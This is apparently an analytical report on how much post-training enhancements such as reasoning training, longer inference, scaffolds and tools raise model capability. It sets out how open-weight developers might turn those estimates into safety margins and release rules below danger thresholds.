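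Davidson and colleagues were not highly confident in the individual figures, but thought that together they showed cheap techniques could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute by one or two orders of magnitude. This seems fair as a claim about what is possible on a suitable test. It gives someone setting a safety margin a reason to seriously consider gains of a factor of 10 or more, but no basis for treating a factor of 5 as the expected gain or 20 as the maximum.

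### The estimate for reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This technique applies much more broadly than a calculator or a browser, so its gain matters more for a release decision than most of the gains in the 2023 survey.

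To estimate the compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. It then used the curve to convert the scores of o1 and its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, into equivalent amounts of pre-training compute. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, with several versions of o1 and with the later o3. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated gains were between 1 and 100, with a central value of around 10. A single model's gain could differ considerably between tests. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens was four times as high on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond.

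The data behind these figures are thin. The calculation needs a reasoning model, the model it started from, and enough related models with known training compute to draw the curve. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training and little else. There were too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute figures for Gemini. The curve also probably understates the gain. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes compute look more effective than it was, so the estimate of how much is needed to match o1 is too low.

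When Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models across its collection of benchmarks, the reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tests with little gain. One explanation is that training gets a clear signal from mathematics answers because a computer can check them automatically, while stories are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the three measures on which progress had sped up were mainly about programming and mathematics.

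Some dangerous abilities are easier to check than others. A program that breaks into a test computer either works or fails, so reinforcement learning can use the result directly. Checking a plan for growing a pathogen requires a laboratory test or an expert's judgment. A gain of 10 on mathematics might therefore be a better guide to hacking than to biology, although no one has calculated a CEG for reasoning on either.

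Reasoning training also costs more than the fine-tuning in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million, for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores close to o1's. That was about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. Most individuals could not afford this, but a company or a state could, so a developer that releases a model without reasoning training should assume that someone else may add it.

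### Better training or longer thinking

A reasoning model improves on its predecessor partly because of its training and partly because it writes far more before it answers. These two effects can be measured separately in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can turn its extended thinking off. Epoch AI calculated the model's gain over 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off and with thinking on, and found that the two effects contributed roughly equally. Since gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from training and 3.2-fold from longer thinking.

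Some of the gain that Epoch AI attributed to training also came with extra inference computation, because 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that longer thinking accounts for most of 3.7 Sonnet's gain over an older model. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different token budgets and drew a line through them. The older model's score lay only slightly below the line, which means that training produced only a small improvement at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the gain came from the newer model's ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long.

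Ord also compared the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. The exact factor depends on how one reads the charts. A rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies a factor of about 4,000 for a 60-point gain.

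These proportions matter commercially because a developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If getting most of the benefit takes 30 times the tokens, every answer at that level costs about 30 times as much. That expense matters a lot to a company with millions of customers, but much less to someone with a few important questions.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but disputes how long the cost will last. It estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It also doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have few points and better training algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. Inference also cannot always replace training, since some tasks are beyond a model at any token budget until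 further reinforcement learning makes them possible.

The fall in price applies only partly to weights that are already public. Some of it comes from cheaper chips and better software for running models, which help anyone with a copy. Much of it comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones, and these don't make the original weights cheaper to run, though the holder of an old model may switch to a newer one.

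Another objection, from Greenblatt (2026) in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, is that models now use more tokens partly because they take on bigger jobs. A program that would take a person a week to write needs more tokens than one that would take an hour. Greenblatt suggested measuring the cost of the model's work as a fraction of the cost of human work. If that fraction stays the same while the model completes longer tasks, the improvement does not come from spending more on each unit of work. Ord replied that data on agents' costs showed some models doing even better than this on short tasks, but accepted Greenblatt's point that the data came from stopping agents early and did not show the best they could do on a small budget.

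The dispute over how to split the gain between reasoning training and longer chains of thought has no single correct answer, because each depends on the other. A model without reasoning training gets little from a chain of thought 30 times as long, and much of the training goes unused if the chain stays short. A developer who has already trained a model to reason can consider only what more thinking would add, but a developer releasing a base model has to allow for both the training and the longer thinking.

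### What extra inference is worth

A rough estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute helps show how much of a CEG extra thinking could explain. Ord cites two older studies, one of them on board games, which both found that 1,000 times the inference compute is equivalent to about 100 times the training compute. That is about 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training.

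*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimated the rate from the published scores of recent models. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as much inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

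If k is the exchange rate, multiplying inference by m is worth a CEG of m^(1/k). The three rates give these results:

| Increase in inference compute | CEG at 1.5 orders | CEG at 1.4 orders | CEG at 1.16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 30 times | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| 100 times | 22 | 27 | 53 |
| 1,000 times | 100 | 139 | 386 |

In the second row, a chain of thought 30 times as long is worth a gain of about 10 or more, which is as large as Epoch AI's whole estimate for reasoning models. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet's answers are two to three times longer, which would be worth 1.6 to 2.1 at the 1.5 rate. That is a substantial part of the 3.2 that an even split gives to training. This supports Ord's position, although the rates are too rough to settle the question.

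AlphaCode, a case from the 2023 survey, fits the last row. It writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. A version with about 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so generating 1,000 times as many candidates gave the smaller model a CEG of over 100.

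Extending the table much further would be unreliable. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute did better at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but on tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more.

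McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these differences directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave recent models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on five tests. The models could summarise their earlier work when it grew too long and could submit many answers. In some runs they learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget in common use.

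| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

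The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the budget less than doubled, from 16 million to 30 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely moved even after a 600-fold increase. Models also differed widely around the averages, with a spread of 10 or 11 points on the first two tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. Even the lower figure is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct, whether or not it could tell which one.

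The result bears most closely on open weights in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Models get confirmation when they solve an exercise, as they often would in a real break-in. A developer that stopped its tests at a smaller token budget would have recorded too low a score for every model.

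More tokens do not always help an agent. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's token budget fourfold, to 32 million, barely changed the preliminary result. Changing the scaffold may also affect token use more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. The tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, but the share of tasks each model solved differed by no more than 8 percentage points. All three scaffolds were established ones, so the result does not rule out a larger gain from a new one.

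None of these 2026 studies gives a new CEG for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, has no later estimate up to September 2026, and Ruiloba Portilla was still using the figure of 10 in August. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes a related approach that may suit a safety margin better. It estimates how high the best post-trained models score for a given amount of pre-training compute and compares them with base models. The gap varies by task. Across model families, base models often scored lower with more compute, whereas the best post-trained scores rose steadily. Base models may therefore be an unreliable baseline for measuring gains.

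### Stating a gain with its inference budget

A CEG has no fixed value until someone says how much inference each model may use. For a hypothetical example, suppose that a plain model scores 40% on a test, and that ten times the training compute adds 15 points. An enhanced version scores 45% with 1,000 tokens per question, 60% with 10,000 and 75% with 100,000. Its CEG is then:

- with 1,000 tokens, 10^(5/15), or about 2
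- with 10,000 tokens, 10^(20/15), or about 22
- with 100,000 tokens, 10^(35/15), or about 215

The CEG also depends on the plain model's token budget. If the plain model had 100,000 tokens too and took a majority vote over many short answers, it might reach 50%. The CEG at equal budgets would then be 10^(25/15), or about 46. That is the gain from the enhancement for someone who would have used the tokens anyway, while 215 is the gain from switching from the plain model's ordinary use to the enhanced model at full length.

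Small experiments show the same effect. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models of ten sizes and fine-tuned them to solve game puzzles. Fine-tuning on the correct moves alone improved the single-attempt success rate at every size. With 16 attempts, the advantage over the same model without fine-tuning shrank as the models grew. The measured gain for the big models would therefore be larger with one attempt than with 16. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning kept more of its advantage over 16 attempts, especially on the harder puzzles.

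The relevant budget for a release decision is what a capable misuser could afford to spend on one important task, which is often far above the budget of a standard benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over inference compute, stating the testing procedure, and comparing models at equal budgets. METR (2026) describes a common alternative, which is to raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score. This works when the curve flattens early, but it is less useful when performance keeps rising at high levels of spending, as it did in the hacking exercises. In those cases, a developer has to choose a budget and state it alongside the gain.

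## Adding up enhancements and projecting them over time

Someone who downloads a model can give it a browser, a scaffold and a verifier at once, and keep adding techniques for years. A safety margin therefore has to allow for combinations of enhancements, including ones invented after the developer publishes the weights. Davidson and colleagues left open how much enhancements can achieve together. The SaferAI write-up mentioned earlier, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* by Lifland, Becker and Campos, gives a formula for combining gains and estimates how fast the total grows each year.

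### Why gains do not simply multiply

Two enhancements with gains of 5 and 4 would give a combined gain of 20 if neither affected the other. In practice, enhancements often overlap. WebGPT finds facts with a browser and RETRO finds them by retrieving similar text from a database, so a model that already has one gains less from the other. Sometimes a new technique replaces an old one, as better agent scaffolds tend to do.

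The published gains also come from different tests. RETRO's gain of 43 was on Wikipedia text and verification's gain of over 26 was on school mathematics, so a single chemistry question is unlikely to benefit fully from both. Inference compute is a further limit. LATS needs about 168 times the usual amount, by a count that its developers confirmed, and verification needs about 200 times. If those factors multiply, using both would take more than 30,000 times the compute of one plain answer.

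But some techniques do combine well. ReACT, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions, raised GPT-3.5's score on HotpotQA by 9 points. LATS raised it by 39 points, and the two together raised it by 49. By the rough conversion used earlier for LATS, the separate compute-equivalent gains are about 4 and 400, and the combined gain is about 1,850, slightly more than their product. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReACT almost redundant, but the scores show almost no overlap. This is only one pair of techniques on one test.

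### A formula for partial overlap

Lifland and colleagues listed 19 techniques from May 2020 to October 2023, using the same five types as the 2023 survey. They first adjusted each gain to reflect a hypothetical average task. For example, WebGPT had a gain of 20 on question answering, but they cut this to 8 because they thought WebGPT helped with about two of the five kinds of task they considered most important.

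They then combined the techniques within each type, two at a time:

combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^c

The exponent c is a judgement about how much two gains overlap. At c = 0 the smaller gain adds nothing, and at c = 1 the two gains multiply in full. The estimate for tools starts with WebGPT's gain of 8. Adding RETRO, with a gain of 2 and an exponent of 0.2, gives 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Adding Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, gives 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16, compared with 112 if all three gains were multiplied in full.

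To combine the five types, they sorted the type totals from highest (C₀) to lowest (C₄) and applied a second formula:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The constant M determines how much each further type adds. They chose 0.6 after weighing the arguments about overlap and checking which values gave plausible results for a few combinations. Their final type totals give:

| Type | Type total | Exponent at M = 0.6 | Contribution to the product |
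|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice | 161 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

The product is about 45,000, which is hard to believe. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a gain that large would mean the techniques of 2023 could make it perform as well as an unenhanced model trained on 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

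One problem is that the total for data rises from 30 for InstructGPT to 134, although the next two techniques listed have an exponent of 0 and should add nothing. If the total stays at 30 until the last technique, it ends at 38 instead of 169, and the overall gain is about 19,000.

The formula is also most sensitive to the highest type total. Doubling the 169 for data doubles the result, while doubling the 16 for tools raises it by only 9%. The highest total is the most likely to be an overestimate, since favourable tests and generous judgements push a type to the top. The write-up limits an enhancement to 100 times the usual inference compute, but it includes verification and LATS, each of which exceeds that limit.

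### The part that remains after the developer's own work

The 45,000 figure is the gain over a model with almost no enhancements, not even solved examples in the prompt. A safety margin only has to cover the remaining gain, which is the total divided by the gain from everything the developer had applied when it tested the model.

Suppose a developer in late 2023 had applied all the data and prompting techniques on the list but no solution choice, scaffolding or tools. At M = 0.6, it had already obtained 169 × 45^0.6, or about 1,660, of the total gain. The remaining gain is 45,000 / 1,660, or about 27. The same calculation with other values of M gives:

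| M | Total gain | Remaining gain for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 680 |
| 1 (simple multiplication) | 860 million | 110,000 |

Lifland and colleagues considered values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, so the remaining gain for this developer could be anywhere from 2 to 680. The developer could almost ignore existing enhancements if the gain were 2, but could hardly release anything near the danger threshold if it were 680.

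More thorough testing reduces the remaining gain. If the developer had also tested the model with all the listed tools and with the best scaffold available before LATS, the remaining gain at M = 0.6 would be about 7 instead of 27. Most of that remaining gain would come from solution choice, which a developer can also test. These figures don't account for techniques that people invent after the release.

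### How fast the total grew

To estimate growth, Lifland and colleagues calculated the total gain at each date a new technique appeared and drew a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale. At M = 0.6, the line rises by 1 order of magnitude a year. Their other values of M give different rates, which I convert to multiples below.

| M | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
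|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 | 1,600 |

The growth rate also depends on the starting point. The first technique on the list, few-shot prompting, has a gain of 26 in May 2020. Growth from 26 to 45,000 by October 2023 is about 0.95 orders of magnitude a year. If the starting point is instead 1, the value just before few-shot prompting, the rate is about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year.

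Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the rate too seriously. Many of the newer techniques, especially scaffolds, use more compute than the older ones, so part of the apparent progress comes from extra compute. But the list also leaves out techniques whose gain nobody could calculate. They expected the two errors to roughly cancel, but had no data to check this.

A more basic problem is that researchers did not test all the techniques on the list on the same model. They tested few-shot prompting on GPT-3 and many of the scaffolds on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The same technique can help one model more than another. OpenAI has said, for example, that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5. If researchers increasingly develop techniques that suit larger models, the total can keep rising even while new techniques add less and less to each older model.

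There is little to compare the rate with. Epoch AI lists an informal figure from Anthropic of a factor of 3 per year, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude, which is just below the bottom of the SaferAI range.

### The ceiling set by the base model

A straight line on a logarithmic scale implies that a model can keep improving forever. Lifland and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the base model probably limits how much enhancements can add. For example, they considered it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming, so they put its maximum gain on that task below 10,000. Their formula has no such limit, and its total of 45,000 already exceeds that figure.

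If developers knew that enhancements could never give a model a gain of more than 30 on a dangerous task, they would not have to add another order of magnitude to the safety margin for each year the weights stay in circulation. But the GPT-2 example is a thought experiment, and the write-up contains no measured ceiling for any model. The ceiling probably also depends on the task. A model that knows the relevant chemistry but makes careless mistakes may improve a great deal with more attempts and a checker, while one that cannot follow the chemistry may not.

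### Three trends that are easy to confuse

AI systems improve because people find new techniques for existing models and because developers train better models. Lifland and colleagues distinguished three trends: newer techniques on the same model, newer models with the same techniques, and both changes together. Scores they collected on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, illustrate how these trends differ. Reflexion is a scaffold in which the model reviews its failed attempts and tries again.

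| Model | No scaffold | Reflexion (March 2023) | LATS (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 91% | 94% |

New scaffolds raised the frozen GPT-3.5's score by 39 points. Switching to GPT-4 without a scaffold added 31 points, and both changes together added 46. The 79% for GPT-4 is an average of four published scores that ranged from 67% to 87%, so small differences in the table mean little.

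After someone publishes a model's weights, only the first trend describes what can happen to them. That trend depends on the model. LATS added 39 points to GPT-3.5 but only 15 to GPT-4, which had less room to improve on this test.

Most published rates of AI progress do not measure how quickly a released model can be enhanced. Epoch AI published one researcher's best guess that software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms, reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Compounded over two years, that interval becomes 4 to 2,500. Much of this progress probably comes from better training data, and developers have to train a new model to benefit from improvements in pre-training, including better pre-training datasets.

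Ten times a year is not necessarily a safe upper limit for a frozen model. The studies behind the guess do not fully capture post-training improvements, and a scaffold that uses 100 times as much inference compute can raise a model's score without any change in training efficiency. The general rate could therefore be too high or too low for published weights.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is even further from the frozen-model trend. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level as new models appeared between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a factor of about 60 per year using a weighted average of the results, or 16 using the median. After considering other evidence, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

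Every step in that trend comes from a different model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. This shows that Alibaba had become better at training models, but the weights of Qwen2.5-72B were no more capable than before.

Catch-up rates do help estimate how much time a developer gains by keeping weights private. If the rate is 20 times a year, then a year after a developer trains a model with $50 million of compute, someone else could match it for about $2.5 million. A developer might reasonably consider this when deciding whether to publish the weights, but it should not use the factor of 20 to estimate how much its own model will improve.

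### A test on Llama 3

Testing the projection requires a model that its developer improved after release without repeating the pre-training, and a larger model from the same family for comparison. Meta's Llama 3 models come close. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. About four and a half months later, in December, it released Llama 3.3, a new version with 70 billion parameters. Meta claimed that Llama 3.3 performed similarly to the 405-billion-parameter model (quoted in Willison, 2024).

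Meta appears to have changed only the post-training. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose about their models, lists no separate base model for Llama 3.3. A profile of the model, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, gives more than 15 trillion training tokens and a cutoff of December 2023, the same as for Llama 3.1. This is consistent with an unchanged base model but does not prove it.

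According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training the largest version on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 5.8 times as much compute. The scores below come from Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* and from the profile. The last column uses the interpolation and lower-bound methods described earlier.

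| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 1 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version) | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 | about 1.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 | over 5.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | not needed | 77.0 | 73.8 | over 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | not needed | 50.5 | 49.0 | over 5.8 |

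At 1 order of magnitude a year, SaferAI projects a gain of 2.4 over four and a half months. Its slowest and fastest rates give 1.7 and 4. The central projection of 2.4 is too high for MMLU, a little high for MMLU Pro and less than half the lower bound for MATH. No single growth rate would have been right for all five tests.

The evidence for some of the lower bounds is weak. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a lead of 1.5 points is about three questions. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 405B scored barely higher than the 70B version despite its extra compute, and interpolation from those two models gives an absurd compute-equivalent gain of about 1,600. A line from the 8B version, which scored 80.4, to the 405B version gives a gain of about 9.

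The comparison may also understate the gain. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on more than 200 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal amount, and the test covers none of the new tools or scaffolds that outsiders might add. But Meta had its own post-training team and could have used the 405-billion-parameter model as a teacher, whereas someone trying to improve the strongest available model would have no stronger model to use. Some of the improvement may also have come from techniques that Meta already knew in July but had not yet applied.

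With those reservations, the case shows that within five months a model can improve on some tasks as much as it would have with several times the training compute, while its general knowledge hardly changes. A developer would need different projections for the risk that a model performs hazardous calculations and the risk that it recalls hazardous facts.

### When AI agents do the research

Past growth rates come from a period when people did nearly all the work of inventing and testing enhancements, but AI agents are now doing more of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out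 that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

Some evidence also suggests that overall progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

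These figures describe new models, so they do not show that enhancements for frozen models are arriving any faster. A faster rate would have a large effect on a safety margin. At 1 order of magnitude a year, the gain after two years is 100. At 1.4 times that rate, it would be about 630, and at 1.9 times, about 6,300, unless the model reached its ceiling first. Agents could also make it easier for outsiders to improve published weights, because they can do some of the skilled work that enhancements require in addition to a small amount of compute.

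### Tracking scores instead of compute

Lifland and colleagues came to doubt that compute was the right unit for long projections. Nobody would train a plain model 10,000 times larger without changing anything else, so over many orders of magnitude it becomes unclear what the larger model would be. They tentatively recommended that future work mainly track raw performance on tests relevant to the danger in question.

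One proposed experiment would keep the base model fixed and run many combinations of enhancements on it, which would show directly how much the techniques overlap. Code for many of the techniques is freely available, so the experiment is simple in principle, though it would probably run into practical difficulties.

A developer could do much the same with an older open model. Suppose the model solved 30% of a set of hacking exercises with the best techniques available at its release, 38% with those of a year later and 43% with those of the year after that. New techniques would have added 8 percentage points in the first year and 5 in the second, for a total of 13. The developer could measure this without choosing a value for M or estimating the training compute of a model that does not exist. But a newer model might gain more or less from the same techniques, which is a reason to test the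 release candidate as well.

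## From a compute multiplier to a distance below a danger threshold

To use a compute-equivalent gain in deciding whether a model is safe to publish, a developer has to convert it into a predicted score on dangerous tasks and compare that score with the danger threshold. A gain of 10 is not enough on its own, because ten times the training compute might take one model past the threshold and leave another well below it.

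### The release rule

Suppose a developer has a suite of dangerous tasks, such as hacking exercises, and records the share that a model completes. As before, C is the model's training compute and f(C) is the expected score for its family at that compute. T is the score at the danger threshold, and m is the allowance, the largest remaining gain the developer wants to guard against. The rule is:

release only if f(mC) < T

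For a hypothetical example, take a model that scores 20% when the threshold is 50%. To predict its score at higher compute, assume a logistic curve, the most common kind of sigmoid. On this curve the log-odds of success rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here p is the score, a is a constant, and the slope b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 when b = 1 and by about 7.4 when b = 2.

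A score of 20% means odds of 1:4, or log-odds of −1.39. A score of 50% means even odds, or log-odds of 0. The model therefore has to gain 1.39 to reach the threshold, which takes this multiple of its training compute:

distance = 10^(1.39 / b)

The table gives the distance for several slopes, with the results for an allowance of 10.

| Slope b | Distance to the threshold | Predicted score at 10 times the compute | Highest measured score that passes |
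|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 590 times | 29% | 38% |
| 1 | 24 times | 40% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 53% | 18% |
| 2 | 5 times | 65% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 times | 83% | 5% |

With a measured score of 20%, the developer can release the model if b = 1 but not if b = 2. The last column gives the same allowance in percentage points. For a gain of 10, the margin below the threshold must be 23 points if b = 1 and 38 points if b = 2. Davidson and colleagues suggested creating a buffer by lowering the pass mark, which amounts to choosing a number in this column directly.

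### Estimating the slope on dangerous tasks

The obvious way to find b is to run the suite on a smaller model from the same family. If a model with a tenth of the compute scores 8%, the slope is about 1, and if it scores 3%, the slope is about 2. On a suite of 100 tasks, those scores are only five tasks apart, so a smaller model that completed five tasks would be compatible with either slope. Taking its score at face value would put the threshold about 8 times away. The release decision could then depend on whether the smaller model happened to solve three more tasks. A longer suite and more model sizes would reduce this error, but every score would still lie below the threshold, so the developer would have to extrapolate the curve up to it, which is the part that matters most.

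The slope also depends on how carefully the developer tests each model. If the developer spends a month finding good prompts for the smaller model and a day on the larger one, the smaller model's score goes up, the slope looks flatter, and the threshold looks further away. Someone judging a margin should check that the developer put the same effort into eliciting the capabilities of every model on the curve.

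Guessing and faulty questions also affect the estimated slope. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. If GPT-4 took about 65 times as much training compute, a logistic curve from 0% to 100% fitted to these scores has a slope of 1.2. But random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and errors in the questions make it very hard to score above about 93%. A curve from 25% to 93% fitted to the same scores has a slope of 1.8. In the hypothetical example, the threshold would be a factor of 16 away with a slope of 1.2 but a factor of 6 away with a slope of 1.8, so an allowance of 10 would pass with the first slope and fail with the second. Both slopes are probably too steep as measures of compute alone, since GPT-4 also had better data and post-training.

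Slopes also differ between subjects. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with a known spread of human scores. It estimates that the models differ by perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. GPT-4's advantage was 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.4 on the verbal GRE. The post estimates a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with very wide error bars.

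To see how this spread affects a margin, suppose a developer sets its threshold at the level of the median human expert, and its model performs at the 20th percentile, which is 0.84 standard deviations lower. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was exactly tenfold, the model would need 48 times as much compute to reach the threshold at the SAT rate of progress, but only 4 times as much at the GRE verbal rate. A developer who used the slope from the wrong exam could misjudge the distance by a factor of 12.

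Using a slope from other developers' models is no safer, because a curve through models from different families mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better methods. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, although both used the same amount of training compute. So f has to describe models that share the release candidate's data, design and post-training.

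### Using a capability index to find the slope

A general capability index can help when a family has only two or three models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The method also gives each test its own slope, which reflects how sharply the test separates strong from weak candidates.

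This splits the slope into two parts. Suppose a family gains k index points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the log-odds of success on the dangerous suite rise by s for each index point. Then:

b = k × s

For example, if k is 12 and s is 0.1, b is 1.2. Splitting b into k and s lets the developer use any model with an index score to estimate s, whoever made it and whether or not its training compute is public. The developer needs its own model family only to estimate k.

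Both parts have weaknesses. A model trained heavily on code may be better at hacking than other models with the same index score, so s would not fit it. Epoch AI combines the index with compute data to separate the effect of compute from that of better software, but it has few data points. One of its researchers has acknowledged that his similar analysis assumed all AI companies had equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. A critic calculated that correcting this could make the estimated rate of software progress up to nine times slower.

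### Applying a gain from one field to another

If the developer can test an enhancement on the dangerous suite itself, it doesn't need the slope. The CEG is defined as the multiple of compute that gives the enhanced score, so converting that score into compute and back returns the same score, and any error in the slope cancels out. The compute unit becomes useful, and risky, when the developer applies a gain measured on one test to another.

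Suppose an enhancement raises the log-odds on a mathematics test by g, and both tests follow logistic curves. The CEG on mathematics is 10^(g / b_maths). Using that figure in the release rule gives:

predicted rise in log-odds on the dangerous suite = g × (b_danger / b_maths)

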